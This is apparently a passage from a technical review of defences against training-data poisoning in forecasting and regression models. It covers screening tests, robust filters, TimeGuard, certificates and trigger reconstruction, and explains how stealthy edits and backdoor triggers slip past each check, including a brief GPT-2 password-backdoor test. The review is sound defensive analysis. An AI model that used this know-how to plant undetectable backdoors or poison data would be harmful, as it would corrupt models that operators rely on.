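| Reported attack size (normal range = 1) | 0.58 to 22.6 | 0.83 to 1.0 |
| Signals in the model | Two, then four for some attacks | Three or four |
| Steps per window | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Scaling of normal data | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Limit on the model's output | None reported | −1 to 1 |

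The differences in window length and number of signals can't explain the reversal. Longer windows generally made poisoning harder, so they should have helped the later detectors. For two attacks on the same tank, both studies used the same four signals, but poisoning failed in the first study and succeeded in the second.

The attacks themselves are a more likely reason. Most of the recorded ones pushed a sensor far beyond its normal range, and in both studies' tests on artificial waves, attacks beyond the normal range were harder to plant. The later study also left out the three attacks on flow and pressure sensors, which included the most extreme readings. (The papers don't measure attack size in quite the same way, so the ranges in the table are only roughly comparable.)

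Simulation may also have made the attacks easier. Kravchik and colleagues didn't have the true sensor values from the attack days, so they applied similar changes to readings from normal operation. In a real attack, the controller reacts to the false reading, and the pumps and other tanks respond. A simulation that changes only one sensor leaves out those responses. The two studies also differed in scaling, output layer and training procedure, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

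Even in the later study, poisoning often took a lot of work. In many of the tests on artificial waves, the attacker needed several times as many poisoned sequences as the original training set contained. Longer windows also made poisoning harder on the plant data. For one attack, the step-by-step method needed 1 poisoned sequence with two-step windows and 32 with thirty-step windows. Longer windows lowered the detector's F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. A lower alert threshold blocked some attacks completely, and on this dataset the threshold could be as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms.

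Neither study shows how well a forecaster would resist altered targets. An autoencoder reconstructs the readings it receives, and these attackers were trying to make it accept a particular false signal, not to worsen forecasts. The alert threshold also provided much of the protection by keeping obvious changes out of the training data. A forecaster retrained on every new reading lacks that protection, so an attacker wouldn't need to introduce changes gradually.

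## Screening training data for altered targets

Checks on a training set vary widely in how much effort they take and what the auditor needs to run them. Exact comparisons with other records come first because they need no statistics, followed by tests of how well a model fits the data, and then methods that examine a trained model.

### Comparing the windows with other records

If the training data arrive already cut into windows, the auditor can cut the original series again with the same L, H and scaling, and compare the two sets of windows. A difference beyond rounding means someone changed a window or made a processing mistake. The comparison also detects the target-only AR(1) edit, which residual tests miss.

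If the original series is unavailable, overlapping windows allow a partial check, because all copies of a reading should match. However, the last H readings appear only as targets, so someone who changes every copy of one of them leaves no mismatch. The check is also useless if the supplier spaces the windows too far apart to share any readings.

Neither comparison detects a series edit, because windows cut from an altered series match that series. Statistical tests can't always detect one either. For example, the consistent version of the AR(1) edit produces a series that follows an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.86, as an unaltered record of such a process would.

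To find a series edit like that, the auditor needs a second record that the attacker couldn't change, though it doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose the differences between two meters normally have a standard deviation of 0.2. The consistent edit changes readings by 0.46 (root mean square), which would raise the standard deviation of the differences to about 0.5. With 100 independent differences, the standard deviation would typically vary by only 0.014 by chance.

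### Residual tests and CUSUM

Without a second record, the auditor can fit a model and look for very large residuals or an average that differs from zero. This catches crude edits, but a small, lasting shift may leave every individual residual looking normal. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a quality-control method that adds up the evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the latest forecast error divided by its usual standard deviation, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the auditor wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold h. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts.

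Suppose the errors shift upward by 0.5, with k = 0.25 and h = 8. The sum grows by 0.25 per step on average, which gives an estimate of 8 / 0.25 = 32 steps to reach the threshold. The true average is about 29, because the sum can't fall below zero during runs of low errors. With no shift and independent, normally distributed errors, a false alarm occurs about once every 740 steps, or about once a month for hourly data.

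The errors should come from a model fitted to data from before the suspected change. A least-squares model with an intercept has residuals that average zero over its own training data, so a constant shift throughout the record would not show up in them. CUSUM is better suited to an edit that starts partway through, for example on the day someone compromised a meter.

Autocorrelation causes more false alarms in CUSUM because high errors arrive in runs, and the sum grows through each run. By a rough calculation, an autocorrelation of 0.8 leads to one false alarm every 75 steps instead of every 740. The easiest fix is to use one-step errors, which are independent if the model is right. If the errors are still correlated, the auditor can estimate the autocorrelation from a trusted stretch of data and, if it is 0.8, run CUSUM on e_t − 0.8e_{t−1}.

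That correction restores the false-alarm rate but makes the shift harder to detect. The shift shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only from 1 to 0.6, leaving a shift of 0.17 standard deviations. At the same false-alarm rate, detection takes about 120 steps. Alternatively, one can keep the original errors and raise the threshold, using long blocks of trusted data to measure the false-alarm rate.

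CUSUM can also detect a change in a coefficient. If the AR(1) edit starts partway through the record, a model fitted to the earlier data has errors of noise + 0.06 × the previous value. These errors still average zero, so an ordinary CUSUM of the errors misses the edit. But the product of the error and the previous value averages 0.17, a tenth of its standard deviation, and a CUSUM of these products would detect the edit in roughly 200 steps. These figures come from theory, not from tests on poisoned data, and a genuine change in the process would also trigger the CUSUM.

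### Filters that remove suspicious examples

Auditors can use filters from robust regression to try to remove false examples before or during training. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) proposes one called TRIM for linear models. Suppose a dataset has n genuine examples and p false ones. TRIM fits a model to n examples chosen at random, keeps the n examples from the whole dataset with the smallest residuals, and refits the model to those. It repeats the last two steps until the error on the kept examples stops changing. TRIM requires p as an input, but the auditor rarely knows it.

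Jagielski and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that holds if TRIM finds the best possible set of n examples. When p is 20% of n, the resulting model's mean squared error on at least 80% of the honest examples is at most 1.25 times a clean model's error. The model could still fit the remaining honest examples badly, and TRIM may return a worse set.

The TRIM defence was tested on house prices, loan interest rates and warfarin doses. The attacks raised error to as much as 155.7 times its clean level, but with TRIM it usually stayed within 1% of that level. Huber regression was much less reliable, and in one house-price test it made the error 3.28 times as high as with no defence. None of these datasets was a time series.

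TRIM can go wrong on the company's windows. After the target-only edit to the first window, which moved θ from −0.8 to −0.6, that window has a residual of 1.2, while two honest windows have residuals of 1.4. If TRIM starts with the first window, the third and either of the others, it stops at θ = −0.44, which is further from the honest value of −0.8 than the unfiltered −0.6. If it starts with the three honest windows, it leaves out the false one but stops at θ = −1, which is as far from −0.8 as −0.6 is. Four windows are too few for a fair test, but a false example can have a small residual in a large dataset too.

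*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a filter called Proda, which fits a model to each of many small random groups of training examples. For each model, Proda picks out the training examples with the smallest errors and refits to those, then returns the refitted model with the lowest error (summarised in Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, 2026). Proda uses many groups so that at least one is likely to contain only clean examples. If 20% of examples are poisoned, a group of five has a 33% chance of being entirely clean, so with 29 groups, the chance that none is clean is only one in 100,000.

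This is harder for forecasters with many inputs. Five windows can't determine the 96 coefficients of a linear model with 96 inputs, and a random group of 96 windows would contain no altered targets only about once in two billion draws. Wen and colleagues also assume independent, normally distributed errors. They tested Proda on data about house prices, loans, health care and bike sharing, where at most 20% of the examples were false.

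SEVER, another filter, compares the examples' gradients, which measure how strongly each example pulls on the model. For least squares, the gradient is proportional to the residual times the inputs. SEVER finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. In the company's altered windows, the gradients are 2.4, −1.4, 0.4 and −1.4, so SEVER would pick out the false first window.

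None of these filters can find the AR(1) edit. The edit leaves the least-squares residuals unchanged for any set of windows a filter fits, so each filter would keep the same windows as it would with clean data and return a coefficient 0.06 too high.

### Using a small trusted set

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) requires some examples that the auditor knows are unaltered. As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain, it looks for the training examples that most influence the model's error on that trusted set.

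Trusted data can expose the AR(1) edit because they don't contain it. On trusted windows, the altered model's error is the usual noise minus 0.06 times the previous value, so the product of the error and the previous value averages −0.17 instead of zero. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 400 trusted windows, or 1,600 for an edit half as large.

This comparison shows that the model is wrong, but not which targets are false, because the edit changed nearly all of them slightly. If the trusted readings are from a later period than the training data, real drift could also explain the gap. Trusted windows are unlikely to expose a backdoor unless some of their inputs contain the trigger.

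### How filters cope with a stealthy attacker

Most tests of these filters use attackers who try only to cause as much damage as possible. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues added the risk of detection to the attacker's objective:

maximise w × damage − (1 − w) × detection risk

Damage is the model's error on clean validation data, and the detection risk depends on how far the false examples lie from a clean model's predictions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescaled both so that neither dominated. With w = 1, the attacker tries only to cause damage, and with w = 0.1, the attacker mostly tries to avoid detection.

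The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and could falsify both inputs and targets in up to 45% of the training examples. The datasets covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances.

When no defence was used, error rose less if the attacker cared more about staying hidden. A filter can therefore limit damage even if it removes no false examples, because an attacker who expects one has to make changes that do less harm.

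The filters did poorly. On linear models with w = 1, some lowered test error only when fewer than about 15% of the examples were false, and raised it in other cases. With w = 0.1, most gave a worse model than using no filter. Huber regression did badly on every dataset except the appliance data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER on neural networks with two hidden layers, using the loan and heart-disease data. Most of the filters again failed against stealthy attacks, and on the loan data they did worse overall than they had with linear models.

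Filtering can make a model worse. In a small synthetic example where the false points lay close to the genuine ones, TRIM removed several genuine points but no false ones, and the filtered model ended up further from the clean model than the unfiltered one did. As the share of false points grows, they pull the fitted line toward them, until the errors on genuine points are at least as large as those on false points. In another synthetic example, this began at around 24% false points, even though TRIM was given their exact number.

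The set-up may also have made the filters look worse than they are. In the main tests, filters that needed a removal rate always removed 40% of the examples. If only 10% were false, even a filter that ranked the examples perfectly would discard a third of the correct ones. But an auditor who doesn't know how many examples are false also has to guess a rate.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter, BayesClean, that requires neither a removal rate nor trusted data. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which estimates a range of plausible coefficients instead of a single set. For an example with inputs x, the model predicts a mean μ and a variance of

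σ² = 1/β + xᵀΣx

The first term is the estimated noise variance, and the second reflects uncertainty about the coefficients, whose covariance is Σ. If altered examples conflict with unaltered ones, the residuals grow, which raises the noise estimate and therefore σ². BayesClean accepts targets within 0.5σ of the predicted mean, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ away for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, it also rejected the flagged examples.

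With normally distributed errors, keeping only examples within 0.5σ of the prediction would discard about 62% of the unaltered data. The published formula also seems wrong. It accepts a target y if |y| ≤ |μ + 0.5σ|, so with a prediction of μ = −2 and σ = 1, it would reject a target of exactly −2. The description suggests that the intended rule is |y − μ| ≤ 0.5σ.

On linear models, TRIM, SEVER and Proda usually worked well when few examples were false, but worse as the share of false examples grew. BayesClean helped more consistently. It did about as well as the others against crude attacks with few false examples, and better than most once more than 20% to 30% of examples were false, even when the attacker tried to stay hidden. DUTI also did well, except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted examples for a model with 13 inputs.

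BayesClean was also competitive in most of the neural-network tests, although it uses a linear model to decide what to remove. It was most useful against stealthy attacks with many false examples. But defences harmed the network more often than they harmed linear models.

All these experiments treat examples as independent. The appliance data are a time series from one house, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split every dataset at random to keep drift from affecting the results. Like the other filters, BayesClean would miss the AR(1) edit. On a series that drifts, it might also reject unaltered recent windows that no longer follow the older pattern.

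The tests with many false examples still matter for forecasting, because windows overlap, so a few false readings can affect a large share of them. Many of those windows would be only slightly wrong, though, unlike the false examples in these experiments.

### Scoring individual time points

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *TimeInf*, adapt influence scores to time series. An influence score estimates how much a training example changes a model's parameters or error. For a linear autoregression, the influence of training window i on the error in window j is

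I(i, j) = −r_j x_jᵀ H⁻¹ x_i r_i

Here x holds a window's inputs, r is its residual, and H is the average of xxᵀ over the training windows. A negative score means giving window i more weight would reduce the error in window j. TimeInf scores a single reading by averaging over all windows that contain it.

Measuring a reading's influence on test windows shows whether it helps or harms forecasts. To find anomalies, Zhang and colleagues instead measure each window's influence on itself, whose size is r_i² × x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i. This is large when a window has a large residual r_i and unusual inputs x_i. They fitted autoregressions of order 100 to the contaminated data and compared the scores with the labelled anomalies. The table compares TimeInf with the best other method on each measure.

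| Dataset | AUC, TimeInf | AUC, best other | F1, TimeInf | F1, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR (various fields) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| NAB-Traffic | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

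TimeInf had the highest AUC on the first five datasets, mostly by small margins, but the best F1 score on only two of them. The F1 comparison favoured the other methods because each could use the better of two thresholds, one of which was set using the true number of anomalies.

SWaT is the most relevant dataset here because its anomalies come from cyberattacks. Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding unusual individual points, did far better on it than TimeInf. Zhang and colleagues blame unreliable labels for TimeInf's weak results on SWaT and several other datasets. They show convincing examples of bad labels in some of those datasets, but none from SWaT.

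Even a good score on natural anomalies, such as sensor faults, wouldn't show that TimeInf can find deliberate edits, because someone editing a series may try to make it look normal. The seller's shift of profit from quarter two to quarter three is a small example. With the buyer's one-coefficient model, the unaltered quarter six has the highest self-influence score (3.06), and the altered quarter three has the lowest (1.23). The edit made the early quarters smoother, so the later ones look odd by comparison.

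The scores do reflect which data help a model forecast. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the blocks that TimeInf rated most helpful and retrained a linear model. In a road-traffic dataset, removing 30% of the blocks lowered R² (the share of variation the model explains) by more than 10%, compared with less than 2% when other methods chose the blocks. An auditor could use such scores to decide which readings to check first against outside records.

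Using every fiftieth window instead of all of them cut the AUC on SMAP from 0.73 to 0.58. For datasets with several series, Zhang and colleagues scored each series separately and averaged the scores, which could make an attack on only a few series harder to detect.

### Looking for a signal shared across examples

A backdoor attack adds the same trigger to many training examples and gives them similar false targets, so the model may become unusually sensitive to the trigger. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, look for this sensitivity in the input Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the model's loss curves as its inputs change. Its leading eigenvector is the pattern of input changes along which the loss curves most sharply, and in a poisoned model this pattern may resemble the trigger.

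In one experiment, 10% of the images of digits other than zero were given a small cross in the corner and relabelled as zeros. A simple classifier trained on this data lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, but adding the cross to test images changed its answer on about 80% of them. The leading eigenvector clearly showed the cross. Removing the part of each input that matched this eigenvector made the cross much less effective, with little harm to ordinary accuracy.

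The method became less reliable on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lowering the share of poisoned images removed the signal well before it disabled the backdoor. The result was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In a small test on the language model GPT-2, which ranked words by their weight in the leading eigenvector, the words of a secret password rose from below 30,000th place to the top 100, but other words still had far more weight.

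Granziol and Flynn acknowledge that their theory covers linear regression, not deep networks, and that they consider only the same signal added to many examples. They suggest checking raw data before training, but the input Hessian comes from a trained model, so an auditor would first have to train one on the suspect data.

They didn't test forecasters, where interpretation could be harder. For a linear model with one output, the input Hessian contains only products of the fitted coefficients, so it adds nothing to the coefficients themselves. Even a clean forecaster can be expected to respond strongly to recent readings, and that could hide a weak trigger. The auditor may need a clean model for comparison to distinguish a trigger from this normal response.

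### Which checks suit which edits

This table shows which edits each check can find. It assumes that the attacker wrote any planted shapes into the series itself, as in BackTime.

| Check | Extreme target-only edits | Small target-only edits that follow the inputs | Consistent series edits | Planted shapes with a trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the windows | Yes | Yes | No | No | Exact comparison |
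| Compare the series with a second record | No | No | Yes | Yes | Direct comparison |
| CUSUM, with a model from before the edit | Yes, if the edits last | Slowly, using error × input | Slowly, if the average or a coefficient changes | Unlikely | Theory |
| TRIM, Proda, SEVER | Often, if there are few | No | Not if residuals look normal | Untested | Independent records |
| DUTI or a similar trusted set | Often | Shows that the model is wrong, with enough data | Shows that the model is wrong, with enough data | Unlikely without the trigger | Independent records |
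| BayesClean | Often | No | Not if residuals look normal | Untested | Independent records |
| TimeInf self-influence | Often | No | Not if residuals look normal | Untested | Time series, mostly natural anomalies |
| Input Hessian | Unlikely | Only with a clean model for comparison | Only with a clean model for comparison | Possibly | Images and text |

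## Training on suspect data and checking the result

Screening may not settle whether the targets were altered, and the defender may have no other data. The defender can still train in a way that limits the effect of false targets, and test the finished model before relying on it.

### Losses that limit large residuals

With squared error, a target's pull on the model grows with its residual, so one wildly false target can do a lot of damage. Huber's loss limits this pull:

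loss(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − ½c² otherwise

Here r is the residual and c is a threshold, often 1.345 times the standard deviation of the noise. Beyond c the loss rises linearly, so the pull stays fixed at c. In the AR(1) example with 1,000 points, moving one target by 100, in a window whose input is 5, shifts the least-squares coefficient by 0.18 and the Huber coefficient by about 0.003. Moving the target by a million would not make the Huber shift any larger. This limit is why Huber regression did so well in Müller and colleagues' warfarin test, where the false targets were extreme.

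The small coordinated AR(1) edit leaves every residual unchanged, so training with any loss that depends only on the residuals, including Huber loss and absolute error, gives a coefficient exactly 0.06 too high.

Huber's loss doesn't limit the inputs either. A window's pull is its input times the capped residual, so a series edit that creates a huge input still has a large effect. If someone raises one of the 1,000 readings from about 0 to 200, the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.05 with least squares and to about 0.68 with Huber's loss. (Any range check would catch a reading that large.)

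Backdoors seem to survive this kind of loss too. Nguyen and colleagues used a version of Huber's loss by default, apparently even for their undefended models, and those models still learned the planted shapes. BackTime keeps its planted shape within 0.4 standard deviations of the last unaltered reading, so many of the residuals are probably small enough that the loss is still quadratic.

### How TimeGuard chooses its training data

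TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, trains only on data it considers reliable, and needs no trusted set to start from. It decides separately for each window and each channel, because an attack on 30% of the channels leaves the other 70% usable. The training loss is

Σ m_{t,c} × loss_{t,c} / Σ m_{t,c}

where m_{t,c} is 1 if channel c of the window at time t is in the reliable pool, and 0 if not. A zero removes only that channel's targets from the loss. The model still receives the channel's readings as inputs when it forecasts the others.

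Two filters pick the initial pool. For the first, TimeGuard trains a second network of the same design to reconstruct each window's inputs from its targets, and keeps the 20% of windows in each channel with the lowest error. This assumes that an attack teaches the model to predict the shape from the trigger, but doesn't make it easier to reconstruct the trigger from the shape. That seems doubtful for a fixed trigger, since the same trigger comes before every planted shape and a network could learn to reconstruct it.

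The second filter removes windows that are too similar to others. TimeGuard correlates each window with the others in its channel, giving most weight to the boundary between inputs and targets, where a trigger meets its shape. The weight falls to 61% two steps from the boundary and to 14% at four steps. The distance between two windows is one minus their correlation, and a window's score is its average distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows share a trigger and a shape, so their scores should be low. TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the highest scores. Only windows that pass both filters enter the pool, which would be 4% of all windows if the filters were unrelated.

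Nguyen and colleagues support the second filter with a bound, from kernel regression, on the gap between the forecast and the attacker's shape. The bound shrinks as the poisoned inputs get closer to a triggered input. Because it is an upper bound, it shows that a tight cluster is enough for a backdoor to work, but not that a backdoor needs one.

After ten epochs (passes through the training data) on the initial pool, TimeGuard trains for 90 more. It rebuilds the pool at each of these epochs, raising its size steadily from 20% to 50% of the windows. For a channel with 1,000 windows, TimeGuard starts this stage by taking the 300 windows with the highest distance scores and keeping the 200 that the model fits best. By the end, it takes 750 and keeps 500. It now measures distance only to windows outside the pool, where the poisoned windows should be collecting.

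The distance term makes up for the weakness of selecting by loss alone by excluding the 250 most repetitive windows, even if the model fits them perfectly. Genuine data also repeat, so the rule may exclude ordinary days too.

### How well TimeGuard worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard on the same three datasets and three forecasters they had used to test thirteen existing defences. The table compares TimeGuard with PDB, the best of those thirteen, which does need trusted data. The attacks are BackTime, the fixed random trigger and FreqBack, which learns one trigger for all windows. All figures are averages over the three forecasters.

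| Dataset | Attack | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Planted-forecast error, no defence | Planted-forecast error, PDB | Planted-forecast error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | Random | 17.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 |
| | FreqBack | 17.6 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 26.0 | 57.8 |
| | BackTime | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | Random | 11.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 177.6 |
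| | FreqBack | 10.1 | 10.8 | 13.4 | 58.3 | 188.8 |
| | BackTime | 10.8 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| ETTm1 | Random | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 2.97 | 6.48 |
| | FreqBack | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| | BackTime | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard's main claims are a planted-forecast error 1.96 times PDB's and a clean error within 5% of the undefended model's, both on PEMS03. On ETTm1, clean error rose by 8% to 18%, and TimeGuard barely beat PDB against BackTime.

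The level to aim for is that of an unattacked model, about 36 on PEMS03, so the 1.96-fold gain doesn't mean twice the protection. Against BackTime, TimeGuard's 39.3 is close to that level, while PDB's 22.4 suggests that part of the backdoor survived. This is good evidence for TimeGuard. Against the random trigger, though, TimeGuard's 104.7 is nearly three times the unattacked figure, which raises the same doubt as PDB's 54.7, but more strongly.

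TimeGuard needs the channel-by-channel decisions, as its failure on whole windows showed. The table below gives the effect on PEMS03 of removing the other parts.

| Version | Planted-forecast error, random trigger | Planted-forecast error, BackTime | Clean error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TimeGuard | 104.7 | 39.3 | 18.0 |
| Without the backward filter | 104.4 | 39.6 | 18.6 |
| Without the initial distance filter | 104.5 | 38.3 | 18.4 |
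| Without either initial filter | 91.8 | 38.6 | 18.3 |
| Selection by loss alone as the pool grows | 76.4 | 22.9 | 20.1 |

Removing the two initial filters changed little, although Nguyen and colleagues call them critical. The distance term in the later stage had a far larger effect. Even the 76.4 in the last row overstates how well selection by loss alone worked. It is the average of 194.0 for SimpleTM, 15.8 for FEDformer and 19.5 for TimesNet, and the defence failed completely for the last two.

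When Nguyen and colleagues adapted BackTime to get past both filters, the planted-forecast error with TimeGuard fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still twice the 15.3 measured without a defense. TimeGuard also helped when BackTime poisoned every channel, raising the error from 13.0 to 25.3. It was somewhat less effective for two of the three forecasters at horizons of 36 and 48 steps, the longest tested. Training with TimeGuard took 58% longer on PEMS03. On a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors, it took 3.5 times as long, and clean error rose by 9%.

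TimeGuard was designed for backdoors, and these experiments don't test it on untargeted changes to targets. There is little reason to expect it to stop the AR(1) edit. That edit creates no cluster of similar windows, and it shifts the coefficient by the same amount whichever windows remain, as with the screening filters.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that altering up to a given number of training labels cannot change a particular prediction. It covers every attack within its assumptions, unlike a test against known attacks.

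One way to get a certificate is to split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. Each altered label can then change at most one vote. Suppose the vote among 21 classifiers is 15 to 6. An attacker has to change five votes to reverse the result, so the prediction is safe against up to four altered labels, even if one false label is enough to control a classifier.

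That last assumption is usually too pessimistic. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues published EnsembleCert, a method that uses the number of label changes each classifier can withstand. If changing any one classifier's vote in the example takes three label changes, the attacker needs 15 in all, so the prediction is safe against 14. When the numbers differ between classifiers, EnsembleCert finds the fewest label changes that would let each rival class overtake the winner. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this gives the exact answer for the ensemble, and the computing time grows only with the square of the number of parts.

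Their second method, ScaLabelCert, uses the kernel description of infinitely wide networks to calculate exactly how many label changes each classifier's prediction can withstand. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, but this one works on standard image datasets. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, splitting the training data into ten parts and using these numbers gave a median certificate up to 26.5% larger than splitting it into 1,000 parts without them.

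The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only labels, not inputs. It is exact for an infinitely wide network, but ordinary networks have only looser bounds. It also covers only classification, where a prediction either changes or doesn't. Any change to a forecaster's continuous targets is likely to shift its forecast a little, so a useful certificate would have to limit the size of that shift.

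If only the training targets are altered and the network is very wide, the kernel formula limits how far the forecast can move. When an attacker can alter r targets by up to ε each, the forecast moves by at most ε times the sum of the r largest weights in absolute value. For example, if the two largest weights are 0.2 and 0.1, altering two targets by up to 3 each can move the forecast by at most 0.9.

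### Splitting a time series into blocks

Voting can also protect against edits to the series if no two forecasters train on the same reading. Assigning windows to forecasters at random would not ensure this. With L = H = 96, one false reading appears in up to 192 windows, so it would probably reach each of 21 forecasters.

The defender can instead cut the record into blocks and drop every window that crosses a boundary, so that each reading can affect only one forecaster. A record of 9,996 hourly values makes 21 blocks of 476. Each block yields 476 − 192 + 1 = 285 windows, so 5,985 of the original 9,805 training examples remain, a loss of 39%.

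The ensemble's forecast at each step ahead is the median of the 21 forecasts. If at most ten blocks contain false values, at least one of the 11 highest forecasts and at least one of the 11 lowest must come from clean blocks. The median is the 11th highest and the 11th lowest, so it must lie within the range of the clean forecasters' predictions.

Eleven false readings, one in each of 11 blocks, remove that guarantee, although they make up only 0.11% of the record. The guarantee survives any unbroken run of up to 4,285 false readings (43% of the record, or about six months), because a run of that length touches at most ten blocks. Blocks therefore defend well against someone who compromised a meter on a particular day, but poorly against a supplier who can edit the whole history.

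The range of clean forecasts may also be wide. Each block covers 20 days, so no forecaster is trained on a full year, and each block contains only two non-overlapping windows. Short blocks are less of a problem for a simple model. In the AR(1) example, a coefficient fitted to one block is typically off by 0.027. But an attacker who controls ten blocks can still push the median up to the highest of the 11 clean estimates, which is 0.044 too high on average, only slightly less than the 0.06 from the original edit.

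Using more blocks would protect against more altered readings, but this soon becomes impractical with long windows. Cutting the same record into 51 blocks of 196 readings would leave five windows per block. Shorter windows help much more. With L = H = 12, the 21 blocks keep 95% of the windows.

The forecasters must share nothing else that depends on the data. For instance, if the defender scales all the blocks by the mean and standard deviation of the full record, a single huge false reading changes the inputs to all 21 forecasters.

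### Comparing the trained model with another

After training, the defender can measure the model's error on a trusted period, such as one before the suspected tampering or one with readings from a separate meter, but the error score alone is a weak test. For example, the AR(1) edit raises the one-step squared error from 1 to 1.01. Even a defender who knew that the error should be 1 would need about 80,000 trusted points to detect the difference at two standard errors.

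A second model, trained on another source, makes the test much sharper. Both models face the same noise at each point, so most of it cancels out when the defender subtracts one squared error from the other. If the second model is right, about 1,600 points are enough. (Testing whether the errors are related to the inputs, as in the screening example, takes only about 400 and needs no second model.)

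The two models' forecasts can also be compared directly, without waiting for outcomes. In the AR(1) example, they differ by 0.06 times the latest value. Estimation error in each source's coefficient limits the comparison. The gap of 0.06 is 2.2 standard errors with 1,000 training points per source and seven with 10,000.

A gap between two sources doesn't show which one has false data, and meters in different places may have different coefficients even if nobody tampered with either. Agreement can also mislead if both sources got their historical data from the same supplier. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a backdoor.

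### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for the hidden pattern by feeding altered inputs to the trained model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a European Space Agency competition in which 217 teams tried this on models that forecast spacecraft telemetry.

The organisers trained a clean model, a neural network called N-HiTS, to predict the next 400 steps of three channels from the previous 400. They then fine-tuned 45 copies, planting a trigger in 44 of them and none in the last. Each trigger was a 75-step pattern that the model repeated in its forecast when the pattern appeared in the input. Poisoning a thirtieth of the original data was enough to plant a trigger, and the poisoned models behaved almost exactly like the clean one when their inputs contained no trigger.

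The teams had the clean model and clean data, but not the poisoned data. They knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy it, though not its shape or the delay. This gave them an equation to work with. If δ is a candidate trigger, X a clean input and f the model, the right δ should satisfy

f(X + δ) − f(X) ≈ δ

A flat line of zeros satisfies this too, so the search also has to favor patterns that change the forecast a lot. The winner began with 35 simple shapes, such as waves and steps, and refined the best using small adjustments and gradient descent. He then repeatedly replaced the candidate with the model's response to it. Like other leading teams, he set channels to zero if they showed no clear response.

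The score is the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, measured on 30 of the models:

| Method | Error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing zero everywhere | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Second place | 0.051 | 1 hour |
| First place | 0.044 | 13 hours |

The all-zero guess scores well because many triggers use only one of the three channels, and only about half the teams beat it. The winner's error was about three-quarters lower than that of the all-zero guess, and most of his reconstructions look very close to the real triggers.

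The result is encouraging for a defender who receives an updated model and still has the previous version. But the task was easier than a real audit. An auditor wouldn't normally know the trigger's length, and a planted shape doesn't have to resemble its trigger. The organisers also dropped triggers that the model didn't learn well. BackTime varies its trigger from window to window and plants a shape that differs from the trigger, so the equation above would not find it. The one trigger-reconstruction method among the thirteen earlier defences had almost no effect on BackTime. Kotowski and colleagues recommend including BackTime and BadTime in future competitions.

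The competition provides little evidence about false alarms because only one model was clean. The top three teams all submitted the correct answer for that model, which was all zeros, but the second-placed team entered the zeros by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle on an answer.

An accurately reconstructed pattern may still have an innocent cause. Kotowski and colleagues point out that a spacecraft manoeuvre or a new sequence of commands can affect a model in a similar way, so someone who knows the system has to judge the pattern. If the auditor has the training record, they can also search it for the reconstructed pattern and check the dates where it appears against manoeuvre logs or a second sensor.
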